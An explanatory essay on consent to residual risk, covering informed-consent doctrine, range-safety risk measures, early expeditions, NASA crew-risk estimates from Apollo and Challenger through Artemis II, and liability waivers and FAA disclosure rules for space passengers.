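# Consent to Residual Risk: Volunteers, Bystanders and the Public Exposed to Powerful Technologies

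## Residual risk and what valid consent requires

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the people in charge of an activity have taken all the safety measures they planned. Every powerful technology leaves some. Some of the people who bear this risk have agreed to it and others have not, and ethics and law treat the two groups very differently. For those who agree, the central idea is informed consent, which comes mainly from medicine. Informed consent is a voluntary authorisation by a competent person who has heard about the relevant risks and understands them.

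Suppose a rocket carries a professional astronaut and a paying passenger over a resident's home. Engineers have tested the engines, planners have kept the route away from cities where they could, and safety officers can destroy the rocket if it strays. The rocket may still explode on the pad or drop debris on a house. The astronaut took the job knowing this, and the passenger bought a ticket. The resident did neither. She is a bystander, someone put at risk by an activity she takes no part in.

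*Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), from the Range Commanders Council, a body of US test and launch ranges, contains separate criteria for "voluntary acceptance" of risk by workers essential to a mission and the oddly named "involuntary acceptance" by the general public. Before a hazardous launch, analysts brief the range commander or a delegate on the residual risks, the key assumptions and the size of the uncertainties, and the commander decides whether the risk is tolerable. This resembles informed consent in most respects, except that the official who is briefed and accepts the risk is not the person the debris might hit.

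Two numbers describe the danger to people on the ground. Individual risk is the probability that one particular person comes to harm. Collective risk is the expected number of people who come to harm, and analysts find it by adding up everyone's individual risk:

collective risk = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here pᵢ is the individual risk of person i, and n is the number of people exposed. Suppose 10,000 people near the flight path each face a 2 in a billion chance of serious injury or death, and a million people further away each face a chance of 3 in 100 billion. The near group contributes 0.00002 and the far group 0.00003. The collective risk is therefore 0.00005, or an average of one casualty in 20,000 such launches, and more than half of it comes from the far group, whose individual risk is close to zero. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same two measures in its guidance, *AC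 450.101-1*. Under the federal *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may begin a flight only if the risks to the public meet set criteria.

The sum is the same whether the harms happen separately or together. A one-in-a-million chance of a crash that kills a hundred people adds as much to it as a hundred separate one-in-a-million chances of a single death. So the Range Commanders Council also wants the commander to see measures of possible catastrophe, such as a plot of the probability of N or more casualties for each N.

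All of this assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. Under uncertainty, unlike well-measured risk, the probability of harm is itself poorly known. For example, a new rocket that would fail on 1% of its flights has a 97% chance of completing its first three safely, but one that would fail on 30% still has a 34% chance. A passenger can therefore learn little from three safe flights about which kind of rocket she is boarding.

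### The conditions of valid consent

The astronaut's or the passenger's agreement counts only if five conditions hold: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity and authorisation. Writers divide these conditions differently. In the *Belmont Report* (1979), the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects named three elements (information, comprehension and voluntariness) and dealt with capacity under comprehension.

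Disclosure means that whoever seeks consent tells the person what she needs to know. A doctor fails to do this if he lies about a prognosis or gives it in Latin terms that the patient cannot follow. People also cannot consent to going without a treatment they have not heard of. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers followed the untreated disease in poor, rural black men and withheld an effective treatment long after it had become generally available, to avoid interrupting the project.

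How much people should be told is harder to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards: what professionals customarily tell patients, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her own values, even if they are unusual. The National Commission thought the first two fell short for research. Custom can't settle what to disclose when the profession has no common understanding yet, and someone who takes on a risk without needing to may want to know much more about it than a patient who needs treatment. The Commission suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer". The paying passenger, who has no need to go to space, is close to such a volunteer.

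People may also fail to understand what they are told. Many participants in placebo-controlled trials do not grasp that they may never get the drug, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not help them, so they overrate the benefits and underrate the risks. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. Longer forms can make it harder to understand the risks, because a complete list of serious ones may be more than anyone can absorb. Philosophers disagree about whether consent without understanding is valid. On a view associated with Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, a person who does not understand has not autonomously authorised anything. Gopal Sreenivasan and others reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, and that an investigator who provides it has met her obligation.

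Coercion and undue influence both undermine voluntariness. The National Commission defined coercion as an overt threat of harm made to get someone to comply. Undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward. The Commission found prisoners a hard case because barring them from research takes away a choice that other people have, yet prison conditions may push them into studies they would otherwise refuse.

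Poverty raises a related difficulty. Suppose a poor man joins a risky trial because he has no other way to get a life-saving drug. If the lack of a decent alternative invalidates his consent, then a rich woman with a fatal disease cannot consent to an unpleasant medicine either, which seems absurd. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer argue that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's does. On that view the man's consent is valid, though the trial would be easier to defend if the investigators gave him the drug whether or not he joined.

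Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. An infant or a comatose patient lacks it, so the decision has to come from a proxy or, for the patient, from an earlier written directive.

The last condition is authorisation, which covers a particular act under a particular description. A different act needs a new authorisation. Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder, and a doctor there found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether and told the staff not to operate. Surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her account, but the New York Court of Appeals, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), had to take it as true for the appeal. On that account, she was competent, she knew what she was agreeing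 to and nobody had threatened her, but her consent covered only the examination.

### What consent changes

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote of the "moral magic" of consent, which makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person. Cutting someone open is ordinarily a grave wrong. A patient who consents to an operation releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut her during it, although her consent does not make the operation any safer.

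Only the person who holds a claim can release others from it. The passenger can sign away her own complaint about the danger of the flight, but not that of the resident below. Consent is valid only if it meets all five conditions, whereas a refusal is usually binding even without them. If a competent patient refuses a beneficial operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct it, present medical practice still forbids operating on him by force.

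There is more agreement that people have this power than about why they should have it. One rationale is that it protects them, because patients and research subjects usually care more about their own welfare than a doctor or investigator does. Other rationales appeal to autonomy or to ownership of one's body, and they imply that a forced transfusion wrongs a Jehovah's Witness even if it saves his life.

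Whether safety limits can replace consent to residual risk depends largely on why consent is required. If consent exists to protect people, strict safety limits might do that instead, perhaps better than a signature would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients could assess that risk reliably, and technical safeguards and democratic decisions may be more useful than consent forms. But if consent expresses a person's authority over what others may do to her, it is hard to see how any safety limit could fully replace asking her.

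### From permission to informed consent

Hippocratic advice to physicians was to "conceal most things from the patient". Courts later began to insist on consent, but historically this required only the patient's permission before treatment started, according to the LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent*. In Schloendorff's case, Judge Benjamin Cardozo, citing earlier decisions from Illinois and Minnesota, wrote that each sane adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the physicians were responsible for the wrong.

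Later law added the duty to inform. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* distinguishes battery claims, in which touching without consent is itself the wrong, from negligence claims, in which the patient must prove that the physician had a duty, breached it and so caused damage. Under either doctrine, consent is invalid if the physician withheld information that might be material to the decision.

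*The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, which set rules for research on human subjects, came out of the trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first article makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and gives each experimenter a personal duty to check the quality of that consent. Even with consent, experimenters may not go ahead if they have prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when they are also subjects, and the risk may never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.

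In the United States, Congress set up the National Commission in 1974. In its Belmont Report of 1979, the Commission derived informed consent from the principle of respect for persons, risk-benefit assessment from beneficence, and the fair selection of subjects from justice. The detailed duties are now in the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out in its *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

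### Why consent works in medicine

Consent works unusually well in medicine. A surgeon knows who the patient will be, so he knows whom to ask. He can operate on one patient and not another, so one person's refusal doesn't stop anyone else from having surgery. Refusing is also a real option. Under the Common Rule, investigators must tell research subjects that they can decline, or leave at any time, without penalty or loss of benefits they would otherwise receive.

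The astronaut and the passenger mostly fit this pattern. The freedom to withdraw fits least well, since nobody can leave a rocket in flight. But a patient under anaesthetic cannot withdraw either, and surgeons rely on the consent she gave beforehand.

The resident fits badly on every count. The operator does not know exactly who will be under the flight path at the time. It cannot launch over only the people who agree, so giving each resident a right to refuse would let any one of them veto the whole launch. A resident can refuse the risk for herself by moving house. The Range Commanders Council's definitions bear on how much of a choice that is. The Council counts an activity as involuntary if the person made no choice that raised her risk, or if more than 99% of the population does it. Its examples include bathing and drinking from glasses. The reasoning seems to be that something nearly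 everyone does is no longer much of a choice.

Public health measures such as new traffic rules can similarly change accident rates on a large scale, yet hardly anyone thinks that each citizen must consent to them, even when the rules are experimental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether clinical ethics and public health need different rules or whether one of them is mistaken.

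### Consenting to a danger nobody can estimate

Even the passenger, who can refuse, may be unable to give informed consent, because it requires her to understand the relevant risks. On a new rocket or in the first human trial of a drug, some of those risks have no reliable probability, and there may be hazards nobody has thought of. It is not obvious how anyone can understand or accept such risks.

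Research codes avoid the problem more than they solve it. *The Nuremberg Code* requires experimenters to disclose the hazards "reasonably to be expected". The Common Rule requires them to describe reasonably foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, to add that the procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable". Federal rules for space passengers include a similar warning.

Bioethicists generally think informed consent is possible when risks are unknown only because the science is at an early stage, a view for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich. Nobody is deceiving the volunteer, because nobody knows the full risks. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev add that poor comprehension does not invalidate consent so long as the volunteer knows her comprehension is poor and withholds judgement about what she doesn't understand. She makes no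 mistake if she accepts that researchers can't tell her what will happen and goes ahead anyway, but she does if she assumes the short list of known risks is complete.

The objection is that people consent to an act under a description, and "unknown hazards" describes almost nothing. Bioethicists usually object when a patient consents in advance to whatever her doctor thinks fit, and a blanket acceptance of unknown harm looks similar. A plausible reply is that the activity can limit what a person consents to even when nobody can specify the possible outcomes. The passenger accepts whatever may go wrong on this flight, in this vehicle, provided the people in charge take proper care. Similarly, the Common Rule allows a consent form to mention unforeseeable risks but not to release the investigator from liability for negligence.

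This reply works only if the ignorance is genuine. An operator that skipped an affordable test cannot claim that the hazard the test would have revealed was unknown. *The Nuremberg Code* similarly requires experimenters to base human experiments on animal experiments and existing knowledge of the problem.

The reply also suggests what an operator must tell the passenger. A bare warning of unknown risks is not enough, because it would be just as true of a bus ride. She needs to know how thin the evidence is: how often the vehicle has flown, what range of failure rates is consistent with that record, which systems have never been tried in flight, and that she may die. The Range Commanders Council expects analysts to show a commander their assumptions and the size of the uncertainties, and there is no obvious reason to tell a passenger less. Under the Common Rule, researchers also promise, where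 appropriate, to pass on significant new findings that might change a subject's mind about continuing. Such a promise helps a passenger only before liftoff, so an operator that learns of a fault the night before must tell her that night.

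## How expeditions and space agencies accept danger to volunteers

Polar explorers accepted extreme danger long before anyone wrote rules for informed consent. The most famous evidence that they understood the danger is a newspaper advertisement that Ernest Shackleton supposedly placed before sailing for Antarctica in the *Endurance* in 1914. It offered low wages, bitter cold and long hours of darkness, with "safe return doubtful".

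Ernest Shackleton's famous job advertisement is probably a myth. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Ernest Shackleton's Famous Job Ad*, amateur historians have searched old newspapers for it since at least the early 2000s, and nobody has claimed the reward for finding it. A 1949 book on advertising dates it to 1900, when Shackleton was about to join someone else's expedition. Garson, in *Famous Ernest Shackleton advertisement in 1944*, a post to a mailing list on American English, gives similar wording from a slightly earlier book, but even that book appeared thirty years after Shackleton's ship sailed. Shackleton did announce his plans in a letter to the London *Times* in December 1913, and he received thousands of applications, according to the UK Antarctic Heritage Trust's *16 interesting facts about Ernest Shackleton*. The applicants would already have known the danger, because news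 that Robert Falcon Scott and his companions had died on the way back from the South Pole had reached Britain in February 1913.

### What expedition members signed

The agreements that expedition members signed dealt more with work and property than with danger. Every member of Douglas Mawson's Australasian Antarctic Expedition of 1911 signed a contract with Mawson. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The contracts*, the contract gave the expedition all the collections and gave Mawson every photograph, including private ones. Members also had to hand over their notes for publication.

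Allan Crawford, a student from Toronto, signed a similar document in 1921 with the explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson's company, the Stefansson Arctic Exploration and Development Company. The *Memorandum of Agreement* required Crawford to obey lawful orders and make scientific observations for $150 a month. Either side could end the arrangement with sixty days' written notice. The agreement does not mention danger.

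Stefansson sent Crawford to Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, with three other men and Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiaq seamstress, to establish a claim for Canada. The supplies ran out. Rauner Library's *Ada Blackjack* (2012) recounts that Crawford and two of the others disappeared in January 1923 while trying to cross the frozen sea to Siberia. The fourth man died on the island, apparently of complications from scurvy, and Blackjack survived alone for several months until a ship came. Crawford had the right to resign but could not use it, because no ship had reached the island in almost two years.

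The contract alone doesn't prove that nobody warned Crawford. *Copies of letters and telegrams between Allan Crawford and Vilhjalmur Stefansson* (Crawford and Stefansson, 1921) shows that Stefansson invited him to Michigan for a "brief conversation" about northern exploration, and they may have discussed the danger there or later. Blackjack's own account of how she joined survives in the papers of Harold Noice, who led the relief party. In that account, as Noice reproduced it, a man named Jordan stopped her in the street in Nome, took her to the federal jail office and told her that four white men wanted an Eskimo woman to sew for them. She asked for a day to think about it. She had time to refuse, but a request to sew didn't adequately describe two years on an Arctic island.

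Refusing a risk was harder once an expedition had left. After ice crushed the *Endurance*, Shackleton ordered his men to drag the boats across the floes. The carpenter, Harry McNish, thought this was a mistake and once refused to take his place in the towing harness, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Harry McNish*. By most accounts, he argued that his duties had ended when the ship was lost. In response, Shackleton read the men the ship's articles, which were their contract. McNish's objection to the hauling was reasonable, because it was damaging the boats, and Shackleton soon stopped it. But by signing on, McNish had agreed to let Shackleton decide which risks he would take later.

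Among mountaineers, at least the climbers had more say. In *Expedition Philosophy*, Houston (1956) drew on three Himalayan expeditions to advise others on how to organise one. The formal agreement he wanted climbers to sign concerned debts and the income from books and lectures. He thought written contracts with porters were impractical. Instead, climbers should explain the duties and agree the rates beforehand, which were three rupees a day as far as base camp and up to seven high on the mountain.

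Houston made the climbers responsible for the porters' safety. He blamed most porter disasters on leaving porters to their own judgement, and wrote that no porter should stay in camp in bad weather without an experienced climber. These rules may well have saved lives, but the porters had much less control over the risks they took than the climbers, who had helped to plan the expedition and knew what they were choosing.

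### Test pilots and the Apollo estimates

NASA at first planned to choose astronauts for Mercury, its first programme to put people in space, through an open competition that balloonists, submariners and doctors could have entered. Spaceline's *NASA Group 1* reports that applicants had to show they would accept hazards comparable to those of research aeroplane flights. President Eisenhower then told NASA to choose from military test pilots. According to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, he wanted to simplify selection, keep out undesirable applicants and avoid security checks.

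NASA considered 508 test pilots and found 110 of them eligible, according to *The 1959 Selection Process and the Original Astronauts*. So many of the first pilots it invited volunteered that it never called the rest. Test pilots were unusually well placed to give consent, although Eisenhower's reasons for choosing them had nothing to do with it. They were used to flying machines with undiscovered faults, and they could question the engineers about technical details. It is less clear how free they felt to say no, since they were serving officers invited by their own government.

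A test pilot's general sense of danger differs from a loss-of-crew probability, which is the estimated chance that a space mission kills its crew. Apollo's planners initially set goals of a 90% chance that a mission would succeed and a 99.9% chance that the crew would survive. General Electric then calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back was below 5%, according to a 1989 article in *IEEE Spectrum* by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch. They reported that NASA's administrator feared such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. NASA relied instead on careful design, backup systems and testing.

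There was a reasonable technical case for dropping the calculation. The estimate was evidently far too pessimistic, since six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon did so and all seven crews came home. A calculation built on guesses about thousands of new parts can easily be wrong by a large factor. But NASA dropped it for fear of bad publicity, and in doing so lost a systematic way to compare dangers. It also had less to tell a crew who wanted to know how likely they were to die.

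### Challenger

NASA still preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities when it put a crew on the Space Shuttle's first flight in 1981. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the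 manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 and those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, while NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000.

Feynman thought the record of earlier rockets was a better guide. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman guessed that mature designs would fail 1 time in 50, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. Managers replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its reliability was necessarily very high. Feynman noted that it was unclear whether they meant that it was high or that it ought to be.

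The Shuttle's safe flights could not establish how likely it was to fail. *Challenger* was lost on the program's 25th flight, and a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure on each flight would complete 24 flights safely about 79% of the time. The condition of the seals was better evidence. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, once to a third of their radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because tests had shown that a seal failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied, so nobody could be confident that it would stop at a third of the radius the next time.

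The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of the manufacturer's initial written advice against launching below 53°F, or of the recent problems with the seals. There is no known record that anyone told the crew, and if those officials did not know, the crew almost certainly did not either.

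Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher from New Hampshire, was one of the seven crew members killed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Richard Feynman wrote that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks, and he suggested that McAuliffe was more aware of the true risk than NASA's management would have had people believe. He was praising her courage more than reporting what NASA had told her. She surely knew that rockets can explode, but that general knowledge was no substitute for being told that the seals on this rocket had been eroding and that engineers wanted to delay the launch. NASA and its contractor had this information before liftoff, and it would have mattered to almost anyone deciding whether to board, so the crew's consent was not informed on that point.

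### What the loss-of-crew figures measure

In March 2026 NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published a report on the lunar landers for Artemis, the programme to return people to the Moon. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) and *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (Spaceflight Now) both covered the report's comparison with earlier programmes. The figures look similar but measure different things.

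| Programme | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Moon missions | 1 in 10 | Estimate |
| Shuttle, as managers saw it | 1 in 100 | What managers believed |
| Early Shuttle flights | 1 in 10 | Estimate calculated years later |
| Shuttle, all flights | 1 in 70 | Approximately the actual loss rate |
| Commercial crew, 210-day mission | 1 in 200 | Threshold |
| Artemis landing mission, lunar operations only | 1 in 40 | Threshold |
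| Artemis landing mission, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | Threshold |

A threshold is the highest risk the agency has decided to accept. It is not a measurement of the spacecraft's actual risk or a guarantee that the risk will stay within the threshold.

The Shuttle figures of 1 in 70 and 1 in 10 are compatible because they cover different periods. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5, which is presumably where the 1 in 70 comes from. That is an average over thirty years, during which engineers found and fixed many faults. The 1 in 10 covers only the early flights and comes from a later analysis of their risk. Apollo's record is also consistent with its own figure of 1 in 10. Nine crews flew to the Moon and all of them came home, which would happen about 39% of the time at that level of risk.

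The OIG says Shuttle managers put the risk at 1 in 100, which is hard to reconcile with Feynman's account, where that was the engineers' estimate and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The two may be describing different managers or different years. If Feynman's figure for managers is the right comparison, they underestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000 rather than ten.

The flight record is still too short to confirm the commercial crew figure either. SpaceX's Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions without losing anyone when NASA OIG published *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. At a risk of 1 in 200 per mission, the chance of 12 safe flights in a row is 94%. At 1 in 20, it is still 54%. Confidence in the lower risk therefore has to come mostly from engineering analysis.

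### Artemis II

Artemis II was the first Artemis mission with people on board. Four astronauts launched on 1 April 2026 to fly around the Moon in an Orion capsule. By then NASA had known for more than three years about a problem with the capsule's heat shield, which has no backup.

Orion's heat shield is a layer of Avcoat, a material that chars away as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. When an uncrewed Orion returned from Artemis I in December 2022, engineers found that chunks of the charred material had broken off. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026) describes the cause, which NASA announced two years later. The Avcoat was not porous enough, so gas became trapped inside and cracked it. The flight path made this worse. Artemis I flew a "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises briefly and then descends for good, and the Avcoat stayed hot long enough for pressure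 to build up inside it.

The shield on Artemis II was even less porous. Replacing it would have delayed an already late programme, so NASA kept it and planned a shorter skip. According to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, the new path would put more stress on the shield but for much less time. NASA expected some charred material to break off again, but less than before.

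Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, argued that NASA still did not understand the cause, because it had no validated model that combined all the relevant physics. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, put the chance of failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, and complained that NASA had not first flown the new path without a crew. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, agreed with Camarda that the physics was incomplete but thought the flight acceptable. NASA's analysis had persuaded him that even if an entire block of Avcoat came off, the carbon-fibre structure behind it would hold and the crew would survive.

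So the disagreement was largely about whether NASA needed to understand the damage fully or only to show that the crew could survive the worst of it. The case bears an uncomfortable resemblance to *Challenger*, where a critical part had also not behaved as designed and officials also argued that there was enough margin. But NASA supported its argument much better this time. It ran months of tests, changed the flight path, and considered the loss of a whole block instead of assuming that the next flight's damage would resemble the last. It also let Olivas see whatever he wanted and commission independent tests. Paul Hill, who chaired an independent review, told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that he had expected to reject NASA's plan but came away reassured. Stahl wrote that two concerned former astronauts appeared to accept the decision after a meeting in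 January. Camarda, at least, did not, and Krishna reported his continuing objections during the flight.

NASA declined to publish an estimate of the probability of losing the crew on the mission. At a briefing in March, Lori Glaze, a senior official, said she would not give a number. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that there was too little data and that NASA had worked on estimates, but he was not sure "we understand what they mean". In those estimates, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the biggest danger, although the damage that destroyed both lost Shuttles began during launch.

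Honeycutt said that about half of new rockets succeed on their first flight, and that a programme that flies regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II between these rates. They measure the chance that a mission does not go as planned, which differs from the chance of death because a crew can survive many failures.

Honeycutt had good reasons to distrust a single number, but they didn't justify giving no estimate. NASA could have published a wide range and explained which assumptions affected it. NASA's public silence also doesn't show what the crew knew. The heat shield damage had been public for years, and the commander, Reid Wiseman, told reporters before launch that this was the first time anyone had put people on the vehicle and that all four crew members were ready. In one respect this crew was better informed without an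 official number than a *Challenger* astronaut would have been with one, because they knew which part had gone wrong and what NASA proposed to do about it.

All four astronauts returned safely. This is only weak evidence about how dangerous the flight was. Suppose that before launch someone thought the two ends of Pope's range equally likely. If the true risk of a fatal failure was 1 in 5, the crew had an 80% chance of coming back. If it was 1 in 50, they had a 98% chance. After a safe return, the probability that the risk was 1 in 5 falls from 50% to

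0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 45%.

The crew's safe return should make someone who was worried before the flight only slightly less worried. NASA would need 89 flights in a row without losing a crew to show from the flight record alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk of losing a crew on each flight is below 1 in 30. The condition of the returned heat shield is better evidence than the crew's survival, because NASA had predicted how the damage would change.

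### The crew's consent and the agency's decision

Before an astronaut can agree to a flight, the agency has to decide that the flight is acceptable. The astronaut's agreement does not justify that decision, because requiring consent puts almost no upper limit on the danger. Francesco Panerai, an aerospace engineer who had once worked on heat protection at NASA, told Stahl that he was "100%" willing to fly on Artemis II. A much riskier mission would probably also attract qualified volunteers, so the agency needs its own reasons for limiting the danger.

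NASA asked an Institute of Medicine committee what to do about missions, such as a journey to Mars, that would exceed the agency's health limits or involve health risks it could not estimate. In *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), the committee rejected both relaxing the limits for everyone and writing a looser set for long missions. Either change would have let NASA expose crews to more danger without justifying it each time. The committee allowed only exceptions granted for particular missions.

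To qualify for an exception, a mission must have exceptional social value, great urgency and benefits that many people will share. NASA must also show that it cannot meet the existing standards and that no alternative would do as well, and it must keep reducing the danger and learning from each flight. The committee required lifelong health care for astronauts and a rigorous consent process that covers both known and unknown risks.

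Six principles underlie these conditions: avoiding harm, beneficence, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, respect for autonomy, fairness and fidelity. Fidelity means that society owes something in return to people who take risks on its behalf. The committee applied the principles to three decisions in sequence. NASA first decides whether missions outside the health standards can ever be acceptable, then whether a particular mission is, and only then which astronauts will go, which is the step where individual consent applies.

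The committee was writing about hazards such as radiation and bone loss, but the same order makes sense for exploding rockets. An astronaut can accept or refuse a mission, but she usually can't redesign it. The lunar landers are an example. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that NASA will have no way to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) adds that the uncrewed test landings need not include the life-support system. NASA officials called this a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule. The crew may well accept a life-support system that has never operated on the Moon. But NASA decided not to test it there first, and the crew's consent does not show that this was a good decision.

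NASA sometimes reduces a risk that volunteers would probably have taken. In February 2026 its independent safety panel warned that the plan for Artemis III, then a lunar landing, involved too many firsts, as The Journal of Space Commerce reported. Two days later NASA announced a redesign that made Artemis III a test in Earth orbit. The agency has been slower to learn from other flights. After Boeing's Starliner capsule had serious problems on its first crewed test in 2024, NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a mishap of the most serious kind.

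An agency also has to consider people who are not on board. The Apollo astronauts could not consent on behalf of everyone on Earth to the small chance that they would bring back dangerous microbes, so NASA quarantined the first crews to return from the Moon's surface.

### When the estimate is wrong tenfold

An astronaut who flew on three early Shuttle missions, believing that each had a 1 in 100 chance of killing her, would have put her total risk at about 3%. If the real chance was 1 in 10 per mission, her total risk was about 27%. Almost anyone would want to know the difference before agreeing to fly.

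Whether her consent was informed depends on what NASA told her about the estimate. If NASA told her that 1 in 100 was a best guess, that the early flights were likely to be the most dangerous and that the true risk could easily be ten times higher, she accepted a range that included the actual risk, and her consent was informed. The case is harder if NASA gave her only the number, in good faith. Her consent might still be valid if consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand the risk, though a number given without its uncertainty is a poor opportunity. If consent requires that she actually understood the risk, hers probably wasn't valid.

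Good faith also requires more than a spokesman who believes what he says. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect the agency's funding, or may have believed it was that safe because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first would be deception. The second is less blameworthy, but it would leave the crew similarly uninformed, because people in the organisation had better information and nobody passed it on.

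Even an astronaut who would have accepted a 1 in 10 chance of death had a right to make that decision. The test pilots may have flown anyway, since they had their own ways of judging a vehicle and probably discounted official figures. It is much less safe to assume this of McAuliffe, who had to rely on what NASA told her, as space tourists and the passengers on the *Titan* submersible later relied on private operators.

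The agency also needs accurate estimates to decide whether to launch. Managers who believe the risk is 1 in 100,000 have little reason to delay a launch over an eroded seal. NASA could not have given the first Shuttle crews the 1 in 10 figure, because it calculated that years later. But it could have shown every crew both the engineers' and the managers' estimates, along with a list of the parts that were not working as designed, which in January 1986 would have included the booster seals.

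## Informed consent and waivers in the law on dangerous travel

Before a dangerous trip, a passenger usually signs a document that records her agreement to go and waives her right to sue if she is hurt. Operators of rockets and submersibles often use such documents, but in medical research the Common Rule prohibits a consent form from releasing the investigator from liability for negligence. A waiver may block a lawsuit even when the passenger's consent was far from informed.

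### Assumption of risk and waivers

Assumption of risk is the legal doctrine that a person who knowingly and freely accepts a danger may lose the right to sue over it. The operator traditionally has to show that the passenger knew of the danger, appreciated how serious it was and chose freely to face it. People often know of a danger without appreciating it. For example, a passenger may know that a submersible has a carbon-fibre hull but not that repeated dives can weaken it.

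Courts can infer from a person's conduct that they accepted a risk. In 1929 Judge Cardozo considered the case of a young man who had broken his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at a Coney Island amusement park. The ride was meant to make people fall over, as its name suggested. The man had won at trial, but the court overturned the verdict. "The timorous may stay at home," Cardozo wrote. He added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been obscure, or so serious that riders would assume someone had taken precautions against them.

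Many states have since cut back this implied form of the doctrine. An operator still has no duty to remove the dangers inherent in an activity, such as falls on a ski slope. But if the operator's negligence created the danger and the customer knowingly went ahead, courts now often reduce her damages by her share of the blame instead of rejecting her claim.

Operators who want more protection ask participants to agree expressly to a waiver, a contract in which they give up injury claims in advance. A waiver can cover even the operator's own negligence. Courts generally hold adults to contracts they sign, even unread ones, so a passenger who signs without reading may well lose her claim even though she has hardly given informed consent.

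States differ on when a waiver fails. Many courts will not enforce one against a claim of gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. In 2007 the California Supreme Court let a family pursue such a claim after a disabled girl drowned at a city camp, although her mother had signed a release. If operators could escape liability even for gross negligence, they would have much less legal reason to take minimal care. In 1963 the same court refused to enforce a release that a hospital demanded from a patient on admission, partly because a sick person has little choice but to sign. Space tourists can't easily use that argument, because they don't need to make the trip.

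Concealment is a separate ground for challenging a waiver. A person who signs one accepts the dangers she has reason to know about, so if the operator hid a worse danger, it obtained her signature by misleading her.

### What operators must tell space passengers

US law on space tourism relies heavily on consent, because Congress has barred the FAA from making most rules to protect the people on board. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, a licensed operator may carry a "space flight participant", the legal term for a passenger, only after she has given written informed consent. The FAA's detailed rules are in the eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006). Before the operator takes her money or agrees to fly her, it must tell her in writing:

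- each known hazard of the mission that could kill, seriously injure or disable her;
- that there are also hazards nobody knows about;
- that she may die or suffer serious injury;
- that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people;
- how many people have flown to space, how many of them died or suffered serious injury, and how many flights with people on board failed catastrophically;
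- how often the operator's own vehicle has flown, what serious mishaps it has had and whether anyone corrected the causes.

The operator must explain the risks in terms that a passenger with no special training can readily understand, and let her ask questions aloud. She then signs and dates a consent form that names the vehicle and states that she understands the risk and is on board voluntarily. The operator must also have flight-tested the vehicle before it carries any passenger.

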